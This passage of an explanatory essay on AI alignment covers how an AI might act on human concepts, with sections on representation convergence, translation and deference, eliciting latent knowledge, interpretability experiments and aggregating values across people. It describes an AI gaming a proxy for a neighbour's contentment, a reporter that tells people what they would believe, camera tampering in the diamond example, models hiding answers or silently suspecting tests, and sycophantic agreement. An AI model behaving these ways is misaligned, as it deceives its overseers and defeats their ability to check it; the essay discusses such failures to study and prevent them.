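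They tested each translation by looking for the closest match among 8,192 real embeddings, where guessing would succeed about 0.01% of the time.

| Test | Share of translations closest to the right text |
|---|---|
| Between five text models, on questions and Wikipedia answers | 82–100% |
| Between the same five models, on medical records | 1–100% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 0–72% |

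For some related models, the lists already matched without translation, but for unrelated ones, the untranslated lists matched no better than chance, so the translation must have used some structure that the models shared. The training was fragile, however. Jha and colleagues had to pick the best of several runs, and when they removed any one of the main training requirements for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

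Studies of image models have found clearer limits. *Nature vs. Nurture* (2026) trained translators between every pair in a varied set of image models. They had limited success, and worked better between models built and trained in similar ways. *MOSAIC* (2026) used a shared list of 64 numbers to translate between models that examine images of diseased tissue. The translation picked out the right image 47% of the time, compared with 81% when a model's output was translated into the shared list and back into the same model, so compression explains only part of the loss. Some models were also easier to translate into than others.

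Researchers also disagree about how to measure convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike by chance, because they have longer lists of numbers and more layers to compare. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing between images and captions many times and measured how much similarity remained. Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. But for a measure of whether two models agree about which items are close neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close neighbours, but not on the distances between items.

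*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of connections and counted how many links two models shared. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain. Most of the agreement disappeared when the distances between linked items also had to match. About 6% remained under a strict setting, in which a 1% difference in distance cut a link's score by almost two-thirds, and 35% to 39% remained under a setting ten times looser.

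If values resemble Ruth's, the distances between concepts matter as well as which concepts are closest to each other. Ruth's utility depends on amounts such as how much happier a joyful person is than a contented one, and two models could disagree about that even if they agree that contentment is closer to joy than to grief.

How far the convergence extends depends on its cause. Ziyin and Chuang proved that in deep linear networks, a simplified kind of neural network, most of the equally good solutions differ inside, as Quine would expect. Yet the usual training method finds solutions that match up to a rotation, even when the networks have different sizes and learn from different data. Their proof also suggests at least six ways this can fail. In these networks, at least, the agreement depends on the training method as well as the data. Larger models also learn from photographs and texts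 that people chose to produce, so they may agree partly because they share a human source. If so, their agreement is encouraging for translating human concepts into AI systems trained on such data, but it is a weaker reason to expect the same of a system that learned from something else.

None of these studies tests the theorem directly, because none checks whether the shared structure satisfies mediation and redundancy. They also compare models with one another, not with people. Finding the right text among 8,192 doesn't show that a translation preserves any particular variable, since a translator could match every message Joan wrote without preserving the difference between the sincere ones and the brave ones.

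### Too few kinds of concept

The theory has its own problem with evidence. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) complains that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins, and very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. Much of the interest in natural latents comes from the hope that they will help with human values, so the missing examples are the ones that matter most. The post proposes a list of concepts on which to try the mathematics:

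- balls in general, and a particular ball called Bluey
- oranges, and a sealed volume of gas
- dogs in general, and a particular dog called Fido
- monogamy and consciousness

The present theory doesn't fully cover even the middle of this list. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, everyday concepts such as cars and trees probably need several latent variables that are natural under different conditions, and the mathematics for combining them was still unfinished.

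Monogamy shows why the last item is harder. We could let X₁ be a couple's public behaviour this year and X₂ their public behaviour next year. If one of them is having a well-hidden affair, neither will reveal it, so monogamy has the same problem as Joan's happiness. Consciousness may be worse, since it isn't clear which two observations would settle whether something is conscious.

Readers of the post suggested concepts that raise other difficulties, such as chairs. A stool, a rocking chair and an aeroplane seat have little in common physically, and we group them mainly because one person can sit on each. An AI that never had to seat anyone might predict how every chair would move or break without grouping them.

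Another reader proposed honesty. Ant traps deceive ants into carrying poison home, but few people would call someone who sets one dishonest. A third reader replied that words like "honest" include a judgement about whether the behaviour is good or bad. If that is right, two agents could agree about everything that anyone will ever say or do and still disagree about which of it is honest. An AI would therefore have to know some of a person's values before it could translate that person's concept of honesty.

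## How could an AI evaluate these values in its own world model?

An AI that helps people has to act on their concepts, even when those concepts may have no equivalent in its own world model. Suppose Ruth wants her neighbour Frank, a widower, to be content. She judges how he is from short chats over the fence. With Frank's agreement, an AI gets readings from his watch, kettle and doorbell. It predicts his sleep, meals and visitors far better than Ruth could, but its world model has no variable for contentment. Ruth asks the AI to do what it can for him.

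Researchers have proposed four ways for the AI to bring Ruth's standards to bear on its plans.

| Proposal | What the AI calculates | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Ruth's utility, with a function of its own variables standing in for contentment | A function that matches her variable | It uses the closest match even if nothing matches well |
| Deference | Ruth's utility, using an estimate of contentment that she has reason to trust | Her beliefs about how accurate the estimate is | She trusts an estimate that is wrong |
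| Reporting | Answers to her questions, from what it knows | Training that favours the truth even where nobody can check it | It learns to give the answers she would give |
| Shared prior | Ruth's expected utility, from her starting beliefs and its own evidence | Her starting beliefs | Those beliefs contain errors that no evidence can correct |

### Translation

Translation needs a function f that takes the AI's variables, Y, and returns a value for Ruth's variable. The AI then chooses the action a that maximizes

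E[u(f(Y)) | do(a)]

The probabilities come from the AI's world model and the utilities from Ruth. *The Pointers Problem* asks for a correspondence that would let an AI combine them. Suppose each week that Frank is content is worth 10 points to Ruth, and f counts him as content in any week when he sleeps at least six hours a night and has a visitor. Suppose also that the AI predicts he will meet both conditions in 70% of weeks if it books him a place at a lunch club and in 50% if it doesn't. Booking the place then has an expected value of 7 points a week, compared with 5 for doing nothing.

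If Frank's contentment were a natural latent, the AI's variables would have to determine it. It probably isn't one, for the same reasons as Joan's happiness, so developers would have to search for the function that agreed best with Ruth's judgements of past weeks. The search would return a function even if none agreed well. Suppose the best one agrees with her in 80 weeks out of 100. That may be good enough for comparing the lunch club with doing nothing. But the AI could also give Frank sleeping pills and have a courier ring his doorbell every Tuesday, which would make f true every week and score 10. The 80% agreement was measured in weeks when nobody was trying to make f true, so it may not hold under this plan.

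Demski thought translation was nearly the right idea, but not quite, partly because it doesn't fail gracefully when there is no good match. He wanted graceful failure to follow from the definition of the AI's goal instead of from an extra rule. Wentworth expected that a good method could return an error in those cases rather than a wrong answer. A minimum standard for the quality of the match wouldn't be enough, as the examples of Edith's ghost and the ash showed.

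### The 2023 experiments on human-like representations

A translation should be easier to learn if the AI already groups things much as people do. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People scored how moral each action was and judged how similar the actions were. A simulated agent then chose actions and received people's moral scores, plus some noise, as its reward. It estimated the score of an unfamiliar action from the scores of similar ones, using fixed similarity judgements from a language model.

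Each agent practised on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps, then chose among the other 25 without learning any more. Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to people's earned more reward and took fewer actions that scored below 50, both during practice and on the new actions.

Repeating the experiment with ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness, mostly produced the same pattern. The exception was an action's difficulty, for which more human-like similarity judgements made practice somewhat safer but gave no reliable benefit on new actions, perhaps because difficulty depends so much on the individual. In a control experiment where the reward was the number of characters in the description, human similarity judgements were not the best choice, so they aren't better for every learning task.

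Wynn and colleagues also ran more than 2,300 simulations with invented moral scores, gradually corrupting the agents' similarity judgements. Below a certain level of accuracy, the agents did worse than one that ignored similarity, which suggests that a bad set of categories can be worse than none. The simulations are otherwise weak evidence, because the researchers calculated the "correct" similarities from the moral scores themselves, and so gave the agents much of what they were supposed to learn. The experiments with real judgements may have a milder version of this problem, since people might call two actions similar partly because both are wrong.

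In Frank's case, the results suggest that an AI would need fewer of Ruth's judgements if it grouped a friend's visit with a call from his daughter, and not with a parcel delivery. But all the actions came from one collection of examples about justice, and their raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States. The experiments also scored each action by its description, so they didn't test whether an AI could judge something hidden, such as how Frank feels.

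### Deference

Demski's own proposal starts with Ruth's beliefs. She can have beliefs about the AI as well as about Frank, including which of them is the better judge of his mood.

Suppose Ruth gives a 60% chance that Frank is content, and thinks that her impression from a chat is right 70% of the time, whether or not he is content. From the AI's record and what she knows of its design, she thinks its verdicts are right 90% of the time. One week Frank chats cheerfully, but the AI's verdict is that he isn't content. If their errors are independent, Ruth's probability that he is content should be

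(0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 28%

So Ruth's own beliefs imply that she should trust the AI over her impression. Demski gave the example of a practising psychiatrist who has a philosophy degree and a doctorate in psychology, and who has won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed someone is over their own. They can do so without understanding the theory, because someone can have a concept of depression without believing they are the best judge of it.

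Demski therefore suggested that an AI should maximize people's values using models that people themselves believe track the things they care about well. According to Ruth's model of the situation, the AI's estimate should correlate robustly with Frank's actual contentment, rather than with her estimate of it. An AI that aimed to match her estimate could copy her impressions, which are right only 70% of the time, or remind Frank to act content whenever she was in the garden. If Ruth trusts the AI, her estimates will tend to move towards its estimates, but that should be a side effect.

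This proposal handles missing translations better. The AI needs only an estimate of contentment that Ruth has good reason to trust, not a variable for contentment itself. If there is no such estimate, the AI has nothing to maximize. The same approach could work for depression, even if depression is only a network of symptoms. Demski thought that when a hidden variable may not objectively exist, it is up to the people who care about it to say what counts as tracking it more accurately.

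The weak point is Ruth's figure of 90%. She can compare the AI's verdicts with Frank's account only for the weeks he later tells her about. The figure might also be right for an AI that only observes Frank and wrong for one that acts on its own verdicts, as the courier's visits show. And an AI that looked for the estimate Ruth would trust most might find the most persuasive one. Using Ruth's beliefs from before the AI did anything would remove its incentive to change them, but wouldn't correct any mistakes she had already made about its accuracy.

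### A diamond in a vault

Ruth would have better reason to trust the AI if she could ask it what it knows and get an honest answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why it is hard to train an AI to answer honestly.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that protects a diamond in a vault by operating a complicated set of locks and other devices. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions. People say which of the predicted videos they like, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos. It might find a sequence that keeps the diamond safe, or one that lets a thief take it while the camera shows a picture of the diamond. People can't follow the actions, and the video would look the same in both cases. But the predictor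 probably couldn't have forecast the false picture without representing the tampering in some way.

ARC considered adding a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". The obvious way to train it is on situations that people fully understand, for instance with a weaker AI whose tampering is easy to spot. Two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training:

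- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each position in space, the reporter can find the position of the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

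Suppose the AI predicts that Frank will greet Ruth warmly on Saturday, after a week of sleeping badly and skipping meals. A direct translator would tell her that he probably isn't content. A human simulator would work out what she would conclude from the greeting, and tell her that he is content.

Training on easy questions can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because people's beliefs about easy questions are true. If Ruth wrongly labelled 2% of the training examples, training would favour the simulator, since a perfect simulator would match all her labels and a perfect translator only 98% of them. *Prizes for ELK proposals* raises a similar worry about any search for a mapping from the AI's model to a person's. The search might find a mapping that translates only the observations correctly and then fills in everything else by reasoning as a human would.

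More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal if they could describe a plausible way for it to fail. A rejected method might still work well in practice.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a family of proposals from contestants to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. The human simulator lacks this sensitivity because it has to give the same answer in two worlds with identical videos, even if the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay in the vault from predictions that it will only appear to.

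### Finding out what models know but don't say

Recent experiments show that language models often contain information that they don't output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book. They trained a simple classifier to recognize correct answers from the models' internal states. It ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than any method based on the models' output probabilities did, by a relative margin of 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

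Sometimes a model hides an answer because of its instructions or training. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) borrows a forensic technique in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and look for a stronger reaction. Applied to the internal states of eight models, the method identified the hidden answer with 70% to 87% accuracy, compared with 28% to 40% for questions the models couldn't answer. After training that removed the knowledge, the signal fell to the level for unknown answers. The method can therefore help determine whether a model is hiding an answer or doesn't know it, but developers can train a model to defeat it.

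Asking a model directly can also work. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied models whose developers had trained them to avoid or deny certain facts. When asked whether their own answers were false, these models judged nearly as well as an uncensored model. But none of the techniques tested for making them answer truthfully removed every falsehood.

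All these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers knew. Nobody has a set of known answers about Frank's contentment, and a classifier trained on Ruth's opinions might learn to recognize her opinions rather than his contentment. So researchers have also looked for methods that depend less on labelled answers.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's internal states. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested oracles on models that gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states. For models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

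*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can score well by reconstructing the text that the other model was reading and answering from that. This resembles the human simulator, because the answer comes from evidence anyone could have read rather than from the model's interpretation of it. Oracles can also fail when the information is there, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in a model's internal states and an oracle being able to put it into words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the developers of one oracle admit it often answers even when its confidence is low. Demski feared that translation would fail in this way, with the system offering its best match when it should report that it has none.

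Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried a method that needs no labelled answers about what the internal states mean. One copy of a model describes an internal state in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate. The reward doesn't depend on a human judge agreeing with the description, so the method avoids one pressure towards human simulation, but it doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

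Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in 16% of tests for destructive behaviour while coding, these descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary use. In a separate exercise, researchers planted a motive in a model, and an AI auditor found it 12% to 15% of the time with access to the descriptions, compared with less than 3% without them.

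The descriptions sometimes invent details. When the text is about a historical dynasty, for example, they might mention a king who isn't in it. Readers can check such details against the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model believes that way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested such claims indirectly in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. When they made the test scenarios more realistic, the descriptions mentioned suspicion less often, as they should if the descriptions reflect what Claude believes. Ruth could try something similar by checking whether the AI's reports about Frank change when his sleep and appetite collapse but his manner at the fence stays the same. If the reports didn't change, she would have reason to suspect a human simulator.

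Developers could also change how they train the AI's answers. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a model to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition was correct, with a reward that often favoured agreeing with the user. Each training example included an accurate description of how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, a case absent from the training examples. It agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions, and its overall accuracy was 73.8% instead of 51.5%. These figures are averages, and three of the nine training runs failed to produce the improvement. To use this method for Frank, developers would have to know how easily Ruth could be misled about him, and the AI would have to work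 out what a judge who couldn't be misled would say.

### Starting from the person's own beliefs

The AI could avoid translating its conclusions into Ruth's terms if it reasoned in her terms from the start. In her review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy proposed that an AI should use both the person's utility function and their prior, the probabilities they start with before seeing the evidence. It would maximize

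E[u(X) | what the AI has observed, do(a)]

Here X contains Ruth's variables and the expectation uses her prior. This is meant to make running the AI rational from her point of view. Kosoy's version attaches utility to the fixed outline of the world described earlier, so Ruth and the AI can both learn a great deal without losing track of what she values.

This seems to leave the AI no room to improve on Ruth's choices. To infer her prior and utility from her behaviour, the AI has to assume that she acts nearly as well as her beliefs allow. An AI with the same beliefs and the same goal should then do roughly what she already does.

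Kosoy answers that the AI can observe and do different things from the valuer. After a cheerful chat, Ruth should be 78% confident that Frank is content. Suppose the AI knows about the chat and also gets nine other signs, such as how he slept and whether he cooked, and that Ruth would consider each sign as reliable as a chat, with independent errors. If seven of the nine are bad, the AI's probability that Frank is content is only about 5%. It has used no belief that Ruth would reject, and she would reach the same figure if she saw the same evidence and did the same calculation. A verdict based on the majority of nine such signs would be right 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a single chat.

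An advanced AI should have better reasoning as well as better sensors. Kosoy handles this by treating a programmable computer as one of the devices the AI can use. Ruth may believe that grief affects sleep in complicated ways but have no idea what a year of readings from Frank's watch implies. The AI can write a program to analyse the readings, run it, and treat the output as another observation. In effect, it can consider hypotheses too complicated for Ruth while still judging them from her starting point.

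The AI also keeps uncertainty that a translation might lose. Suppose Ruth thinks that 5% of people who show every sign of contentment are secretly miserable, and that no evidence could reveal which ones. If Frank shows every sign of contentment, the AI will still assign a 5% chance that he is miserable, however long it watches him. A translation that equated contentment with its signs would put that chance at zero.

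Mistakes in Ruth's prior can be just as persistent. If she is certain that quiet people are content, an AI with her prior will become surer that Frank is content as it records more silence, much as Arthur's family approved of a sedative that kept him quiet. If she is only fairly confident, evidence could change the AI's conclusion, but only if it already counts as relevant under her prior. Her prior is also hard to infer because her choices may fit several combinations of beliefs and values.

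An AI with Ruth's prior would defer to an expert whenever her beliefs implied that she should, since the 28% in the earlier example was calculated from those beliefs. Demski's proposal is less demanding, because the AI can predict with any internal model that works, as long as Ruth has reason to trust its verdicts about Frank. This is closer to how developers build AI systems now, but Ruth would have to judge a model she can't understand. Better methods of reading the model's internal states would give her more evidence.

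## How can values be combined across people who believe in different things?

An AI that started from Ruth's beliefs could serve Ruth, but many decisions affect several people with different beliefs. Since the 1950s, economists have studied how to combine the preferences of such people.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the beliefs it needs

Suppose the members of a group all choose by expected utility, and so does the group as a whole. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions:

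U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Suppose Ana and Bo are planning a village fair and both give rain a 30% chance. An outdoor fair is worth 10 to Ana if it is dry and 0 if it is wet. It is worth 6 to Bo if it is dry and 2 if it is wet. An indoor fair is worth 5 to Ana and 6 to Bo in any weather. With equal weights of 1, the outdoor fair is worth 16 in total if it is dry and 2 if it is wet, which gives an expected total of 11.8. Adding Ana's expected utility, 7, to Bo's, 4.8, gives the same figure. The indoor fair is worth 11, so they should hold the fair outdoors.

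The two calculations match because Ana and Bo agree about the rain. If Bo thought it 60% likely, the outdoor fair would be worth 7 to Ana and 3.6 to Bo by their own beliefs, a total of 10.6. With the average of their two probabilities, 45%, the total would be 9.7. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes shared probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, consider that assumption rather restrictive. They point out that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to get them.

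### A duel that both men want

Their example is a duel that either man could still call off. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and being killed at −5. If each is 85% sure he will win, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting, so both prefer to fight.

Suppose the group gives the two men equal weight. Their utilities add up to −4 whoever dies, so the duel is bad for the group whatever it believes about who will win. The group can't maximize this sum and also respect the men's agreement. Unequal weights could justify this particular duel. But if the stakes can vary freely, then for any positive weights, both men would accept some bet that makes the weighted sum negative whoever wins. The group can avoid the conflict only by giving one of the men zero weight.

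Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a general theorem of this kind for people who satisfy Savage's postulates. The Pareto principle requires a group to respect its members' unanimous preferences. Its weak form applies only when every member strictly prefers one option, while its strong form also applies when some members are indifferent. Mongin showed that, under some technical conditions, a group that satisfies Savage's postulates can meet the weak form only through a kind of dictatorship, in which its probabilities or its utilities are those of one member, and can't meet the strong form at all. Letting the group depart from expected utility doesn't necessarily help, since *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves another impossibility for groups with more flexible preferences.

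### Agreement for opposite reasons

Most economists who discuss the theorem would keep the requirement that the group be rational and give up the Pareto principle. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives a more direct reason to reject the principle. Mongin imagined a poor country with old traditions whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. One group welcomes the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The other group loves that way of life and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. Mongin called this spurious unanimity. He argued that an outside observer needs a reason to build the bridge and can find one only in the people's own reasons, which contradict each other.

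This seems right about an outsider who has to justify the bridge. But the villagers might reply that it is their country and they don't owe anyone a shared reason. Mongin answered that a right to decide is a different principle from the Pareto principle, which concerns preferences whether or not anybody has voted.

Even when people agree on a probability, their combined information can support a very different one. Mongin gave the example of an urn with very few white balls, say one in a hundred. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 1%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew one. If both answer 1%, the average is also 1%, but the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly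 even.

If the two had heard each other's answers, they would have corrected themselves. People should therefore share their evidence before anyone averages their beliefs. The disagreements that remain afterwards are harder.

### Which agreements should count?

Gilboa and colleagues proposed that a group should have to follow its members' unanimous preference between options only when they all agree on the probability of each outcome. The men in the duel disagree about those probabilities, so their agreement no longer binds the group. Gilboa and colleagues proved that a group obeys this restricted rule exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities.

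Surprisingly, the rule constrains the group's beliefs. Suppose every member gives rain a 50% chance. Each is then indifferent between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give rain a 50% chance. The full proof extends this argument to events the members disagree about. In the duel, equal weights give each man a 50% chance of winning, and the duel is worth −2 to each. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the group can still give a member a weight of zero.

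According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), Danan and colleagues restricted unanimity differently, to cases where people have the same tastes about the relevant outcomes. Under their rule, too, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its beliefs are weighted averages of theirs, but the group can hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

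A rule that required people to agree on probabilities would disregard some sensible deals. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014), Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks it has a 30% chance, but he is willing to put up the $1 million for half the profit because he expects to gain 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million on average. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, since both would still want it if Barry also thought the chance was 90%.

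The paper compares this with a bet on the price of oil. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the price will be above $100 and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, so each is happy to bet the other a dollar. But no single probability would make both of them expect to gain. The no-betting test therefore requires that everyone affected prefers the new option given their own beliefs, and that there is at least one belief that would make them all prefer it if they shared it. The company passes this test, but the duel fails because each man would need a better than five-in-six chance of winning, which no shared belief could give them both.

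Nobody has to hold the shared belief. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) proposed a stricter test, in which everyone must prefer the new option under each person's beliefs. Neither test ranks options about which people disagree, so a group that has to choose one policy usually needs a further method, such as averaging.

### More weight for the better predictor

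Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, took the opposite approach and asked what people would agree to if each judged the agreement entirely by their own beliefs. He imagined two parties, perhaps a couple or two nations, deciding whether to build a machine that will act for both. If they can't agree on its policy, they may build rival machines.

In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that policy.

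Critch proved that a policy is efficient, in the sense that no other policy is better for both parties by their own beliefs, only if at each step it maximizes

w₁ P₁(o | do(a)) E₁[U₁] + w₂ P₂(o | do(a)) E₂[U₂]

Here o is everything the machine has observed, a is what it has done so far, and each expectation takes account of both. Each party's expected utility is calculated using that party's own beliefs, and its weight is multiplied by the probability that those beliefs gave to the observations. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red. Their weights are now in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20. A robot that kept the weights equal would have split the cake. If the parties share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum. Desai, Critch and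 Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, derived a more precise version of the result and built a simple agent of this kind to see how it behaves.

The cake policy fails the no-betting test because Alice would prefer it to an even split only if the probability of red were above two-thirds, and Bob only if it were below one-third. One of them will get nothing, and together they will get 30 instead of 40. So Critch's rule requires the kind of bet that the no-betting test disregards. The rule and the test have different purposes, though. Someone who has to justify a policy to the public can reasonably refuse to count a bet as an improvement. Two nations that might otherwise race to build rival machines need terms that both will sign, and each will judge those terms by its own beliefs.

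The shifting weights are still odd as an ethical rule, because people's values gain influence when their forecasts prove accurate. Critch acknowledged that this is a little counterintuitive, but pointed out that an efficient agreement requires it. An efficient agreement can still be unfair, since even a policy that ignores one party completely can be efficient. Critch also assumed that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, they might exchange evidence, or misreport their beliefs to get better terms.

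### The dam and the river spirit

All these rules except Critch's, which allows each party its own set of states, assume that people assign different probabilities to the same possibilities. Suppose Ana and Bo now have to decide whether to build a dam. The electricity would be worth 3 units to each of them. Ana assigns a probability of 0.9 to the river having a spirit. If it does, the dam would harm the spirit, and Ana values that harm at −10 units. Bo has never heard of river spirits.

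Ana expects 3 − 9 = −6 from the dam under her own beliefs, and Bo expects 3. The average is −1.5, so they shouldn't build it. If we instead count Bo as giving the spirit a probability of 0 and use the pooled probability of 0.45, the dam is worth 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 to Ana and 3 to Bo. The average is 0.75, so they should build it. If we use a probability of 0 for everyone, the average is 3.

The pooled figure depends on a probability that Bo doesn't have. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A sceptic who gave the spirit a probability of 0 would bet against it at any odds. Bo has no attitude to such a bet, because his model has no variable for the spirit. If we assign him a probability of 0, we add the spirit to his model and decide what he thinks of it.

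We could just as easily assign Bo a different probability. If we gave him 0.5, as the least committal answer, the pooled probability would be 0.7 and the dam would be worth −0.5 on average. If Ana explained the spirit to Bo and he settled on 0.3, the dam would be worth exactly 0. His present beliefs don't determine which number he would choose. The same is true when any one person becomes aware of something new. He might even come to care about the spirit, which would change his utilities too.

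Adding a possibility that everyone considers impossible can also change the result of the no-betting test. In an example from Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, Abigail and Bart can each keep 2 units of income or put them into a joint project. Abigail is certain of a state in which the project pays her 3 and Bart 0. Bart is certain of a state in which it pays him 3 and Abigail 0. If those are the only states, no shared belief would make both of them want to invest, so the project fails the test. Now add a third state, which both consider impossible, in which the project pays each of them 4. If they thought all three states equally likely, each would expect about 2.3, so the project passes. The paper concludes that we have to take the assumption of an agreed list of states seriously, and Ana and Bo don't have such a list.

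### Four ways to decide, and whom they favour

| Option | Average value of the dam | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Compare only what both models contain | 3 | Bo |
| Use the best available model | 3 if that model has no spirit | Whoever's beliefs are closer to that model |
| Merge the models | −1.5 by their own beliefs; with pooled beliefs, it depends on Bo's new probability | Ana, or whoever the pooled probability happens to suit |
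| Bargain | None, because the parties only have to agree on terms | Whoever has the stronger position without a deal |

*Comparing only shared propositions* leaves out the spirit, because only Ana's model contains it. Ana could answer that Bo's model does contain her distress. If her distress lowered the dam's value to her by 4, the dam would be worth −1 to her and 3 to Bo. The average would be 1, so they would still build it. Counting her distress also replaces what Ana values, the spirit's safety, with her feelings about it.

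*Using the best available model* looks better in a different example. Suppose Ana is a chemist who thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the dam will release arsenic into her well, which she counts as a harm of 10, and Bo has never heard of arsenic. The numbers are the same as before, but it would be absurd to average in a 0 for Bo, or to leave out arsenic because only Ana knows about it. A good model of the river would include the arsenic and leave out the spirit, so this option can treat the two cases differently. However, someone has to decide which model is best. Testing predictions can settle this for arsenic, but not for a spirit that leaves no trace. Even if the spirit doesn't exist, Ana might still have concerns about the river, and a model without spirits can't identify them.

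Pram and Schipper designed a procedure for contracts and public projects that aims to merge the participants' models of the world. In their example, a builder mentions that workers digging near a railway station may or may not find an unexploded wartime bomb. The statement rules nothing out, so it carries no information, but a buyer who had never considered bombs can now ask about the costs. In the procedure, each person reports what the project is worth to them. A mediator combines the considerations from all the reports and shares them with everyone, and people can then revise their reports. This repeats until nobody has anything to add. The mediator then chooses the option with the highest total value, and payments between the participants give each of them a reason to be honest.

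For the dam, Ana reports −6. Bo hears about the spirit and, if this doesn't change his valuation, still reports 3. The total is −3, so they don't build the dam. In a version based on the Clarke mechanism, a standard scheme in which people pay for the losses their reports impose on others, Ana would pay 3 because her report deprived Bo of his electricity. She would also receive a reward for being the only one to mention the spirit, and Bo would have to contribute to it. He might then regret taking part, a problem Pram and Schipper acknowledge.

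The procedure never pools beliefs, so it does not have to deal with Bo's missing probability. It treats Ana's −6 as a matter of taste, although most of it comes from a factual belief that may be false. Pram and Schipper also assume that any two people's considerations can be combined into one richer description. This is easy with a bomb, since anyone who hears about it can add it to their picture of a building site. It is harder if Ana thinks the spirit causes the floods and Bo explains them entirely by rainfall.

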